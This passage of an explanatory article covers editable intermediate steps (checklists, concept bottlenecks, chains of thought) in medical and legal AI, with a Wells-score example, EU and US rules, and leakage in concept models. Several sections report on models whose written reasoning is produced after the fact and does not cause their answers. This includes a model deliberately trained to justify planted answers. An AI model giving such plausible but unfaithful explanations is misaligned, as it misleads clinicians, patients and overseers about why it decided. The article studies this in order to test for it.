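# Inspecting and Editing the Intermediate Steps of Medical and Legal AI Decisions

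## What intermediate structures are and what editing them should do

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medicine and law reach a decision in two stages. They first turn a patient's notes, a scan or the facts of a dispute into an intermediate structure, which is a short set of findings, answers or reasons that a person can read. Then they give a diagnosis, a risk category or a verdict. The intermediate structure is appealing because a doctor who spots a wrong finding can correct it and run the last stage again to try to correct the decision. Whether this works depends on how the system connects the findings to the decision, which a reader cannot tell from the findings alone.

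*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models respond to edits of this kind, calls the input X, the intermediate structure M (for "mediator"), and the decision Y. C is the decision rule, the function that turns M into Y. If the system works as its users hope, Y = C(M).

M can take many forms. It can be a list of concepts, each with a value. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses such a list to grade knee X-rays. X is the image, M holds ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and Y is the severity of osteoarthritis. C is a small neural network that learned to map the ten values to a grade. A checklist is simpler. Each item is true or false, and C adds up the points for the true items and compares the total with a cut-off.

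In law, M can be a set of legal factors, which are typical fact patterns that each favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists the 26 factors of CATO, a classic model of trade-secret disputes. Suppose the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, which favours the plaintiff, but anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart, which favours the defendant. Those two factors are M, and Y is the winner. The factors have no point values, so C cannot be a sum and must come from something else, such as a comparison with decided cases.

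The loosest form is a chain of thought, free text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked how well an 87-year-old man's kidneys clear creatinine might write that his weight of 48 kg is below his ideal weight, so the formula uses his actual weight, and that (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) gives about 25 mL per minute. A reader can check the last step because it is arithmetic. But most chains of thought have no separate C, so readers have to judge whether the conclusion follows.

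We can conclude less from an edit when C doesn't determine a single correct Y. With a points score, every change to M implies exactly one correct Y, and Somov and colleagues chose their tasks for that reason. But two lawyers can disagree about what an edited set of factors implies, and in that case an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that the model ignored the edit.

### Inspection, debugging and intervention

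People do three different things with M, and each needs something different from the system.

Inspection means reading M and comparing it with X. It needs only a readable M, and it can catch errors that a right answer hides. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark medical calculations step by step, checking the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic separately. Under this marking, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that fall presumably reflects a stricter tolerance, since the older scoring accepted any final number within 5% of the truth. But the paper also describes a response that gave the correct final value after several invented facts in its steps.

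Debugging means finding out whether a wrong Y comes from a wrong M or from a faulty step between M and Y. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the items from the notes and ordinary code computes the result, so errors in the two steps can be told apart. The system gave 146 wrong answers on 1,100 test cases. In 80 of them, at least one extracted item was wrong. In the other 66, all the items were correct, and the error came from the code or from details such as rounding and date conventions.

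Two of their cases show why it matters whether an error is in M or C. The first uses the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The model failed to infer high cholesterol from the drug, so the code counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a score of 4 instead of 5. A doctor can fix that by changing one item in M. In the second case, the model correctly extracted a dose of hydrocortisone, but the code searched for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone", and converted the dose as if it were cortisone. It gave 4.89 mg of the replacement steroid instead of 6.029 mg. M was already right, so someone has to fix the error in C.

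This kind of diagnosis works because the code computes every answer from M alone. In a system without that guarantee, a doctor can find a wrong item and mistakenly blame it for a wrong decision.

Intervention means changing M while keeping X the same, then producing Y again. A correction edit replaces a wrong value with the right one, while a counterfactual edit replaces a right value with a wrong one to test whether the decision changes accordingly. Both edits change a value inside the system and leave the patient unchanged. In Koh and colleagues' example of an arthritic knee, correcting the swelling value can improve the predicted grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as long as swelling is informative about it.

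### A worked correction: the Wells score

The Wells score estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The weights below come from *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2020), a guideline from NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatment. In this invented example, a language model has filled in the checklist from a patient's notes, which record a heart rate of 112, a clot in the leg some years ago and a recent hip operation.

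| Item | Points | Model's checklist | After the doctor's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs of a deep vein clot in the leg | 3 | false | false |
| Another diagnosis is less likely than embolism | 3 | false | false |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | true | true |
| Immobile for more than 3 days, or surgery in the previous 4 weeks | 1.5 | true | **false** |
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or the lung | 1.5 | true | true |
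| Coughing up blood | 1 | false | false |
| Cancer (current, recent or palliative) | 1 | false | false |
| **Total** | | **4.5** | **3.0** |

C adds the points for the true items and classifies an embolism as likely if the total is above 4 and unlikely otherwise. The model's checklist gives 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the embolism is "likely", and NICE recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries, immediately if possible.

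The doctor then notices that the operation took place six weeks ago, outside the four-week window. The patient has also been on her feet since, so the doctor changes that item to false, and the total falls to 3.0. The lower score changes the next test. For a score of 4 or less, the flowchart in NICE's *Venous thromboembolism*, a visual summary of the guideline, starts with a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment left by clots as they break down. The scan follows only if that test is positive. Medical Dialogues' *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* describes a similar division in American practice, with a D-dimer test for patients at low or intermediate probability and imaging for those at high probability.

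Not every correct edit should change the decision, and only someone who knows C can tell which ones should. If this patient also had a swollen, painful leg, her score would start at 7.5 and the same correction would bring it to 6.0, still well above the cut-off, so the decision should stay the same. The score must exceed the cut-off, so if she were instead coughing up blood, a corrected score of 4.0 would still mean having the blood test first.

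### The same correction in three systems

Suppose three hypothetical systems receive this patient's notes. Each displays the checklist in the table, with its total of 4.5, and recommends the scan, but each produces that recommendation differently.

In a *rule-bound* system, the decision depends only on M. A model fills in the checklist from the notes, and C turns the checklist into the recommendation. Zhong and colleagues' calculators work this way, as does a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone.

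A *mixed* system computes Y from both X and M. Most language models that fill in a checklist and then write a verdict are mixed, because the patient's notes are still in the model's context when it writes the verdict.

An *after-the-fact* system computes Y from X alone, then writes an M that fits Y. Koh and colleagues describe a similar system, a network that predicts the concepts and the outcome in parallel from the same image.

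Now the doctor changes the surgery item to false and runs the last stage again.

| System | What Y depends on | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound | M | CT scan | D-dimer test |
| Mixed | X and M | CT scan | D-dimer test or CT scan |
| After-the-fact | X | CT scan | CT scan |

The rule-bound system gives the right next test every time, provided that C itself is sound. The after-the-fact system never does, because it uses only the notes, which have not changed. In this failure, called bypass, the system goes from the input to the decision without relying on the intermediate structure. The mixed system is harder to predict because the words "hip operation" are still in the notes, and the model can respond to them whatever the checklist now contains. Koh and colleagues call this route from X to Y a side channel and point out that it prevents anyone from intervening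 on a single concept in isolation. Editing the checklist may change the recommendation for one patient but not for the next.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an after-the-fact system that researchers built on purpose. They put the correct answer into every training prompt, together with a request for plausible reasoning towards it. The reasoning texts they trained the model on were normal worked solutions, the same ones they used for an ordinary baseline model.

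Something similar can happen unintentionally. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small language models four kinds of two-choice question, on subjects such as sports and historical anachronisms. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. On three of the four kinds of question, the classifier usually predicted the final answer very well. It did worst on logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning. Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task.

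Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a planted mistake, more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions flipped in every model. So these models often did not need M to reach their answer, but a bad M could still change it. That looks more like the mixed system than the purely after-the-fact one. Because the models were small and the questions were not medical, the result shows that the pattern exists but is little evidence of how common it is in clinical tools.

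Cox and colleagues also point out that when a counterfactual edit plants a mistake in M and the model still gives the right answer, the model has ignored its stated reasoning. Most users would probably be pleased with the answer, but a model that ignores a planted mistake may also ignore a genuine correction.

### Self-consistency, faithfulness and plausibility

Before the edit, the three imagined systems would all pass the most obvious check, which is to ask whether the decision agrees with the checklist. Somov and colleagues measure this agreement over N cases as

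$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the decision matches what the system's own, unedited M implies, and 0 if it does not. This is self-consistency. All three systems score 1 on the Wells patient, and they could go on scoring 1 for a thousand patients. The after-the-fact system is if anything the best placed to do so, because it writes each M to fit a decision that it already has.

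Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated steps cause the decision, and agreement between the two cannot establish it. Testing it requires changing M to a new value m* and checking whether the new decision equals C(m*). If it doesn't, the model may have bypassed the checklist, or it may have used the corrected checklist and added up the points wrongly.

Researchers disagree about how much external tests can show. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing faithfulness tests, including those that plant mistakes in a chain of thought, measure only self-consistency in a broader sense, because none of them examines the model's inner workings. The answer and the explanation might come from separate pathways that happen to agree. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the tests on the grounds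 that if changing an input changes the output, then the output depended on that input in that context, which is a fact about the model's real reasoning. This defence seems good enough for the doctor with the Wells checklist, who needs to know whether the decision follows her correction. An edit tests that, even if it doesn't show how the model reached the decision.

Reading M more carefully would not settle the matter either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in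 the prediction. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that doesn't prove it reflects how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

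A checklist can also be faithful without being plausible. In the rule-bound system, the checklist with the wrong surgery date was faithful because the system used that date to produce its recommendation, but a doctor who knew the correct date would have found the checklist implausible. Because the system relied on the date, correcting it changed the recommendation. For someone who intends to edit, a faithful checklist with an error is more useful than a convincing one that has no effect on the recommendation.

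Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can differ between models, tasks and even individual inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring that degree an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. A successful correction to one patient's checklist is therefore evidence about that patient and others like her. A mixed system could pass the test on her notes and fail on a longer set of notes that mentions the operation five times.

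## Why medicine and law want reasoning that can be checked and corrected

The doctor who corrected the surgery item in the Wells checklist cared about it because a wrong entry could send her patient for the wrong test, and she would have to answer for the mistake. Judges also answer for their decisions, and the law usually requires them to give their reasons.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

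Missing a pulmonary embolism can kill a patient, and an unnecessary CT scan exposes a patient to radiation and contrast dye. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA*, estimated that misdiagnosis across all diseases kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. The figure is rough because they extrapolated it from error rates for a limited set of diseases.

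When an injured patient sues, courts generally ask whether the doctor gave the care a competent colleague would have given and, if not, whether that failure caused the injury. Advice from software does not excuse the doctor from that standard. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered what happens when a doctor follows or rejects AI advice, and when that advice is right or wrong. They concluded that a doctor in the United States was legally safest following the usual standard of care, whatever the software recommended. Doctors therefore have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

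Suppose the software had displayed only the words "CT scan". The doctor could accept or ignore the advice, but she could not discover that it was based on an operation six weeks earlier without reading the notes and working out the score herself, and then the software would have saved her no work. With the checklist, she can check the seven items instead. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that clinicians cannot justify or contest recommendations they do not understand.

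In law, the reasons are part of the decision. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), an English judge heard experts disagree about the structural condition of a flat and preferred one side's evidence without explaining why. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that without reasons, the losing party cannot tell whether the judge made an error, and so whether there is anything to appeal. In *Hadjianastassiou v Greece* (1992), a military court had convicted an air force officer of disclosing secrets. He had five days to appeal but received the court's full reasons only after the deadline. The higher court then rejected his appeal because the grounds were too vague. The European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

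Someone who can see the inputs to a decision may still be unable to get an error in them corrected. Rebecca Wexler (2017), in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. A board denied him parole after COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, gave him a high score. He found a mistake in one of the inputs, but the company treated the program's weights as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the mistake affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it.

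The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar arrangement in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also noted that the defendant could check the answers listed in his report. Rodríguez's experience suggests that checking the answers is a weak protection when nobody can calculate how a correction would change the score.

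Appeals tie a judge's verdict to the written reasons, even if those reasons are not what led the judge to it. Some judges probably reach a verdict by instinct and then write a judgment to support it, but a higher court can still examine the written reasons and often overturns the verdict if they fail. An AI system that explains its verdicts after the fact has no such tie, so it would return the same verdict even if a lawyer refuted every reason it gave.

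### What the rules require

Rules in the United States and the European Union address parts of this problem. A rule can require a system to give reasons that people can read, to let people override its output, or to give the reasons that actually caused the output. A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

| Rule | Applies from | Readable reasons | Power to override | Reasons that caused the output |
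|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, Criterion 4 | Already in force | Yes | Assumes the doctor decides | Hinted at, with no test |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 2018 | Yes | Human review of some automated decisions | Yes, in principle |

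In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals (Criterion 1). It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results (Criterion 2), and support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it (Criterion 3). It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them (Criterion 4).

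The FDA recommends that software makers meet Criterion 4 by identifying the inputs, describing the algorithm and its validation in plain language, and showing relevant facts about the patient, while noting any missing data. One acceptable example is software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. Another example, software that uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because the doctor cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

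"Influenced" is a causal word, and a strict reader could take it to require a faithful M. But the FDA describes no way to test influence, and its guidance is not binding. A maker could list variables that look medically relevant without ever altering one to see whether the recommendation changes.

The exemption also does not fit editable structures well. A doctor can correct any of the ten findings in Koh and colleagues' knee model, but software of that kind would be a device because it analyses an X-ray, however clear its findings were. A language model that fills in the Wells checklist from written notes avoids that problem, but it may still fail Criterion 4. The FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent decision, and a suspected embolism can be urgent. It also expects urgency to worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's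 suggestion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but the FDA treats it as a device.

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" the output.

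An override changes Y directly, unlike an edit. The doctor could use the power that Article 14 gives her to cross out "CT scan" and order the D-dimer test herself, even if editing the software's checklist never changed its recommendation. This is enough when she already knows the right answer, but it helps less when C is too complicated to work through in her head, as it may be with a neural network that weighs ten findings.

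Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and tools that help courts interpret facts and law. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary. Even then, device makers may not have to comply with the full article, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the requirement where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

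Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system in making it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

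*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a wrong decision if they do not know the reasons for it. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

The right covers only Annex III systems, so a patient might use it to ask about emergency triage software, but not about a diagnostic device that is high-risk only under Annex I. It is also unclear how much a hospital would have to find out before answering. The hospital could tell the patient that her heart rate and recent operation were the main elements of the decision, copying both from the checklist, without knowing whether the software had used either.

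The starting date is uncertain too. Before the Omnibus, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The sections that the Omnibus postponed do not include Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date did not move. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

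Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this makes it secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions, people can in most cases demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

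The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

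That approach resembles a counterfactual edit, although it changes X instead of M. It also produces statements that can be tested. If the company claims that a higher income would have led to approval, an auditor with access to the system can enter a higher income and check. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude an explanation written to fit a decision the system had already made. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see, and a rule like that could have helped Rodríguez.

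The main limit is the word "solely". A doctor who reviews a checklist before ordering a scan has arguably made the decision herself. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The reasoning might extend to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score, but the case concerned credit. The GDPR's wording could also change, since proposed amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

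### Interpretability, accuracy and misleading explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues for a stricter standard than any of these rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Explanations of black boxes often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is one of them.

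Rudin favors models that people can follow from the start. She compares COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, with a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and previous offences. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. She concludes that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables. With rules that short, Rodríguez could have worked out the effect of a wrong entry by hand.

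A rule-bound system with an editable M provides much of what Rudin wants, but usually only in its last stage. In the knee model, a deep neural network produces the ten findings from the X-ray. A doctor can compare each finding with the image, but she cannot see why the network reported a bone spur. Borra and colleagues are less optimistic than Rudin about removing that network because they think transparent models are often too limited for complex images. The knee model is a compromise between these positions, and its performance is limited by how well the ten findings capture what matters in the X-ray.

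The philosopher Alex John London (2019) questions how much medicine needs explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that they also used lithium for mood disorders without knowing its mechanism. Careful trials can justify a treatment whose mechanism is unknown, while plausible theories of mechanism have led doctors to use treatments that didn't work. London therefore wants regulators to put more weight on a system's proven accuracy at a specific task than on whether anyone can explain it.

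This is a good argument against requiring doctors to understand the inside of a neural network. It is less persuasive against an editable checklist, because the doctor who spots the old operation can correct the software's mistake about her patient without knowing how the software works. A trial that found the software 95% accurate on average would not have revealed that mistake, and aspirin has no patient record to correct. Still, London's argument suggests a reasonable test for editable systems, which is whether they make fewer errors after doctors' corrections than a black box does. If they make more, patients may be better off with the black box.

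*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program that learned from hospital records that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. Software that used the pattern to send such patients home could be dangerous, even though it would look accurate on those same records. A proper trial of the software in use might expose the problem, but reading the rule exposes it before any patient is at risk. Someone would then have to remove the rule itself to correct the error.

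*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also puts validation first. It accepts that current explanation methods can help developers examine a model's behaviour across many cases, but warns against using them to judge single cases. It criticises heat maps, for example, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. If a map highlights the part of a chest X-ray where a doctor can see pneumonia, she might conclude that the model recognised the disease. But the same area contains other features, and the map doesn't show which of them the model used. People tend to assume it used whatever they would have looked for themselves.

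A checklist avoids part of this problem because a doctor can check an item such as "Surgery in the previous four weeks: true" against the notes, whereas a coloured patch makes no statement that a doctor could mark as false. But a doctor who finds all seven items correct will naturally trust the recommendation more, which would be a mistake if the system produced the checklist after the fact.

### Satisfying the rules with an explanation that does nothing

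To comply with the rules, the maker of that after-the-fact system could name its inputs, describe its algorithm and show how the patient's details match the Wells criteria, much as the FDA recommends. The doctor could override the scan, as Article 14 requires. Where Article 86 applies, the hospital could take the main elements of the decision from the checklist. Changing the surgery item would still not change the system's decision. The GDPR's "actually applied" standard, where it applies, is the most serious obstacle to compliance, but neither doctor nor patient could discover a breach by reading the explanation.

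There is some evidence that commercial models produce medical explanations of this kind. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to answer 100 medical exam questions and give their reasoning. Then, one reasoning step at a time, they blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the missing clue. Readers can't tell from the explanation whether the model used that clue, and none of these rules expressly requires anyone to test the explanation with an edit.

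## Correcting concepts in medical image models

A concept bottleneck model can't bypass a doctor's edit, but researchers have found models in which replacing a wrong concept with the right one makes the diagnosis worse. The cause is usually how the developers trained the model or which concepts they chose.

### How the two parts learn

The concept predictor, g, gives each concept in an image x a number, and the outcome predictor, f, is the decision rule. With ĉ for the predicted concepts and ŷ for the predicted outcome:

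$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

To train both parts, developers need images with expert labels for the true concepts c and the true outcome y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these labels.

In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts from the images, while f learns separately to predict the outcome from the experts' concept values. In *sequential* training, g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. If g tends to overrate bone spurs, f can learn to discount them. In *joint* training, g and f learn together by minimising a single loss, a measure of error:

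$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the outcome error on image i, and the second adds up the errors on its concepts. The weight λ controls how much the concept errors count. Suppose a change to g would lower the outcome error by 0.05 but raise the concept error by 0.5. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.45, which would discourage the change during training. With λ = 0.01, the total loss would fall by 0.045, which would encourage it. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary neural network whose intermediate values have no agreed meaning.

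A correction overwrites one number in ĉ. Suppose g predicts 0.4 for a bone spur on a scale from 0 to 3, and a radiologist can see that it should be a 2. She replaces the 0.4 with 2, and the software reruns f but not g, so the other concepts keep their predicted values.

Yes-or-no concepts can be harder to correct, because f often receives a raw score with no fixed maximum, and no particular number means "present". Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also tried giving f probabilities, which a user can set to 0 or 1. This made corrections work better on a bird identification task, but raised the error before any correction from 19.9% to 22.4%.

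### Grading knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues' main medical test used 36,369 examples from a study of people at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3. They measured root mean square error, which is roughly the typical error in grades, with large errors counting for more.

Before any corrections, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The error was 0.418 with sequential or joint training and 0.435 with independent training, against 0.441 for an ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the X-ray. The sequential model also needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Knees are a favourable case, though, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade.

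Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded, always in the same order. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The software looked up the recorded values in the dataset, and no radiologist took part in the test. Nearly all experiments in this field simulate corrections in this way instead of having professionals make them.

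The best training method depended on the number of corrections. With no corrections, independent training did slightly worse than the other methods. It did best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. Hospitals where doctors rarely correct the model might therefore prefer a different training method from hospitals where doctors check every finding.

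In a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error. The predicted concepts no longer matched their intended meanings, and f had adapted to the mismatch. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, even though the two were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. Both results show that a model's accuracy before correction is a poor guide to how much correction will help.

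### Diagnosing skin lesions from a description

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, used a language model to diagnose skin lesions from concepts. First, a vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, scores how well each concept fits a magnified photograph of the lesion. The system turns the high-scoring concepts into a description, for example that the lesion is asymmetrical and has a blurry border. The language model then reads the description and chooses between melanoma and nevus, an ordinary mole.

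A doctor can correct this system by editing a sentence in the description. The system is rule-bound because the language model never receives the photograph. However, nobody can calculate the right answer from the description the way they could from a points score.

*A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024), a preprint by Patrício and colleagues, simulated corrections by replacing every predicted concept with the expert label. MONET, a model for dermatology images, predicted the concepts. The preprint's results below are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

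| Photographs | Language model | Predicted concepts | True concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH² | MMed-Llama 3 (medical) | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| PH² | Mistral 7B (general) | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Derm7pt | MMed-Llama 3 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Derm7pt | Mistral 7B | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| HAM10000 | MMed-Llama 3 | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| HAM10000 | Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 58.0% |

Corrections helped in all six cases, but the gains are probably larger than they would be in a clinic. A dermatologist is unlikely to correct every concept for every patient. The expert labels also follow each dataset's own list of concepts, which may not match MONET's, so some of the gain may come from a better list. MONET was also a weak starting point. With a different concept predictor, ExpLICD, the medical language model scored 78.1% on PH² without any corrections, higher than its score there with true concepts. PH² has only 200 photographs,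 so this difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that improving g can help as much as correcting its predictions.

### Finding the faulty part

Replacing every concept with its true value also helps debug a model. If the errors disappear, they came from g. Any errors that remain must come from f or from the choice of concepts, since every concept value given to f is now correct.

On HAM10000, the medical language model fell 39 points short of perfect balanced accuracy with predicted concepts and 20 points short with true ones, so about half of its shortfall came from errors in the predicted concepts. True concepts helped Mistral less, reducing its shortfall only from 46.5 points to 42. The medical model reached 80% with the same true concepts, so at least 22 of Mistral's remaining 42 points must come from Mistral itself. A developer using Mistral in this system should replace it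 before spending money on a better image model.

To find out whether the problem is f or the list of concepts, a developer can train a new f on the true concept values and measure its accuracy. If two patients have the same values for every listed concept but different diagnoses, no f can get both right. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) used this test as a reference point in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. On skin lesions from HAM10000, an f trained on the true values of 18 concepts separated benign from malignant lesions with 99.9% accuracy. When they removed a large share of the concepts, accuracy fell to 84.0%.

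The new f also has to be flexible enough to capture how concepts combine. In one of Parisini and colleagues' artificial datasets, combinations of concepts completely determined the outcome, but an f that could only take a weighted sum of the concepts reached 68.7%.

Even if g is rarely wrong about any one concept, its errors can add up to many wrong decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which a model checks whether a completed Sudoku is valid. A valid puzzle must meet 27 conditions. If g misjudges each condition 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid puzzles. A treatment guideline that requires a patient to meet every item on a long list would have the same problem.

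Replacing every predicted concept with its true value sometimes increases the error, as it did in Koh and colleagues' model with λ = 0.01. The usual explanation is leakage.

### How leakage makes a true correction harmful

Leakage is information about the outcome that a concept's predicted value carries beyond the concept's meaning. Suppose a melanoma and a harmless mole both have an irregular border, but g scores the melanoma's border at 0.9 and the mole's at 0.7. The outcome predictor f diagnoses melanoma if the score is above 0.8.

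Before any correction, both scores are above 0.5, so the model has correctly found an irregular border in each photograph, and both diagnoses are right. Then a dermatologist examines the mole, sees that its border is clearly irregular and changes its score from 0.7 to 1.0. Her correction is accurate, but the score is now above 0.8, so the model misdiagnoses the mole as melanoma. During training, g had learned to use the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 to encode something it had detected in the image other than the border, and the correction erased that information.

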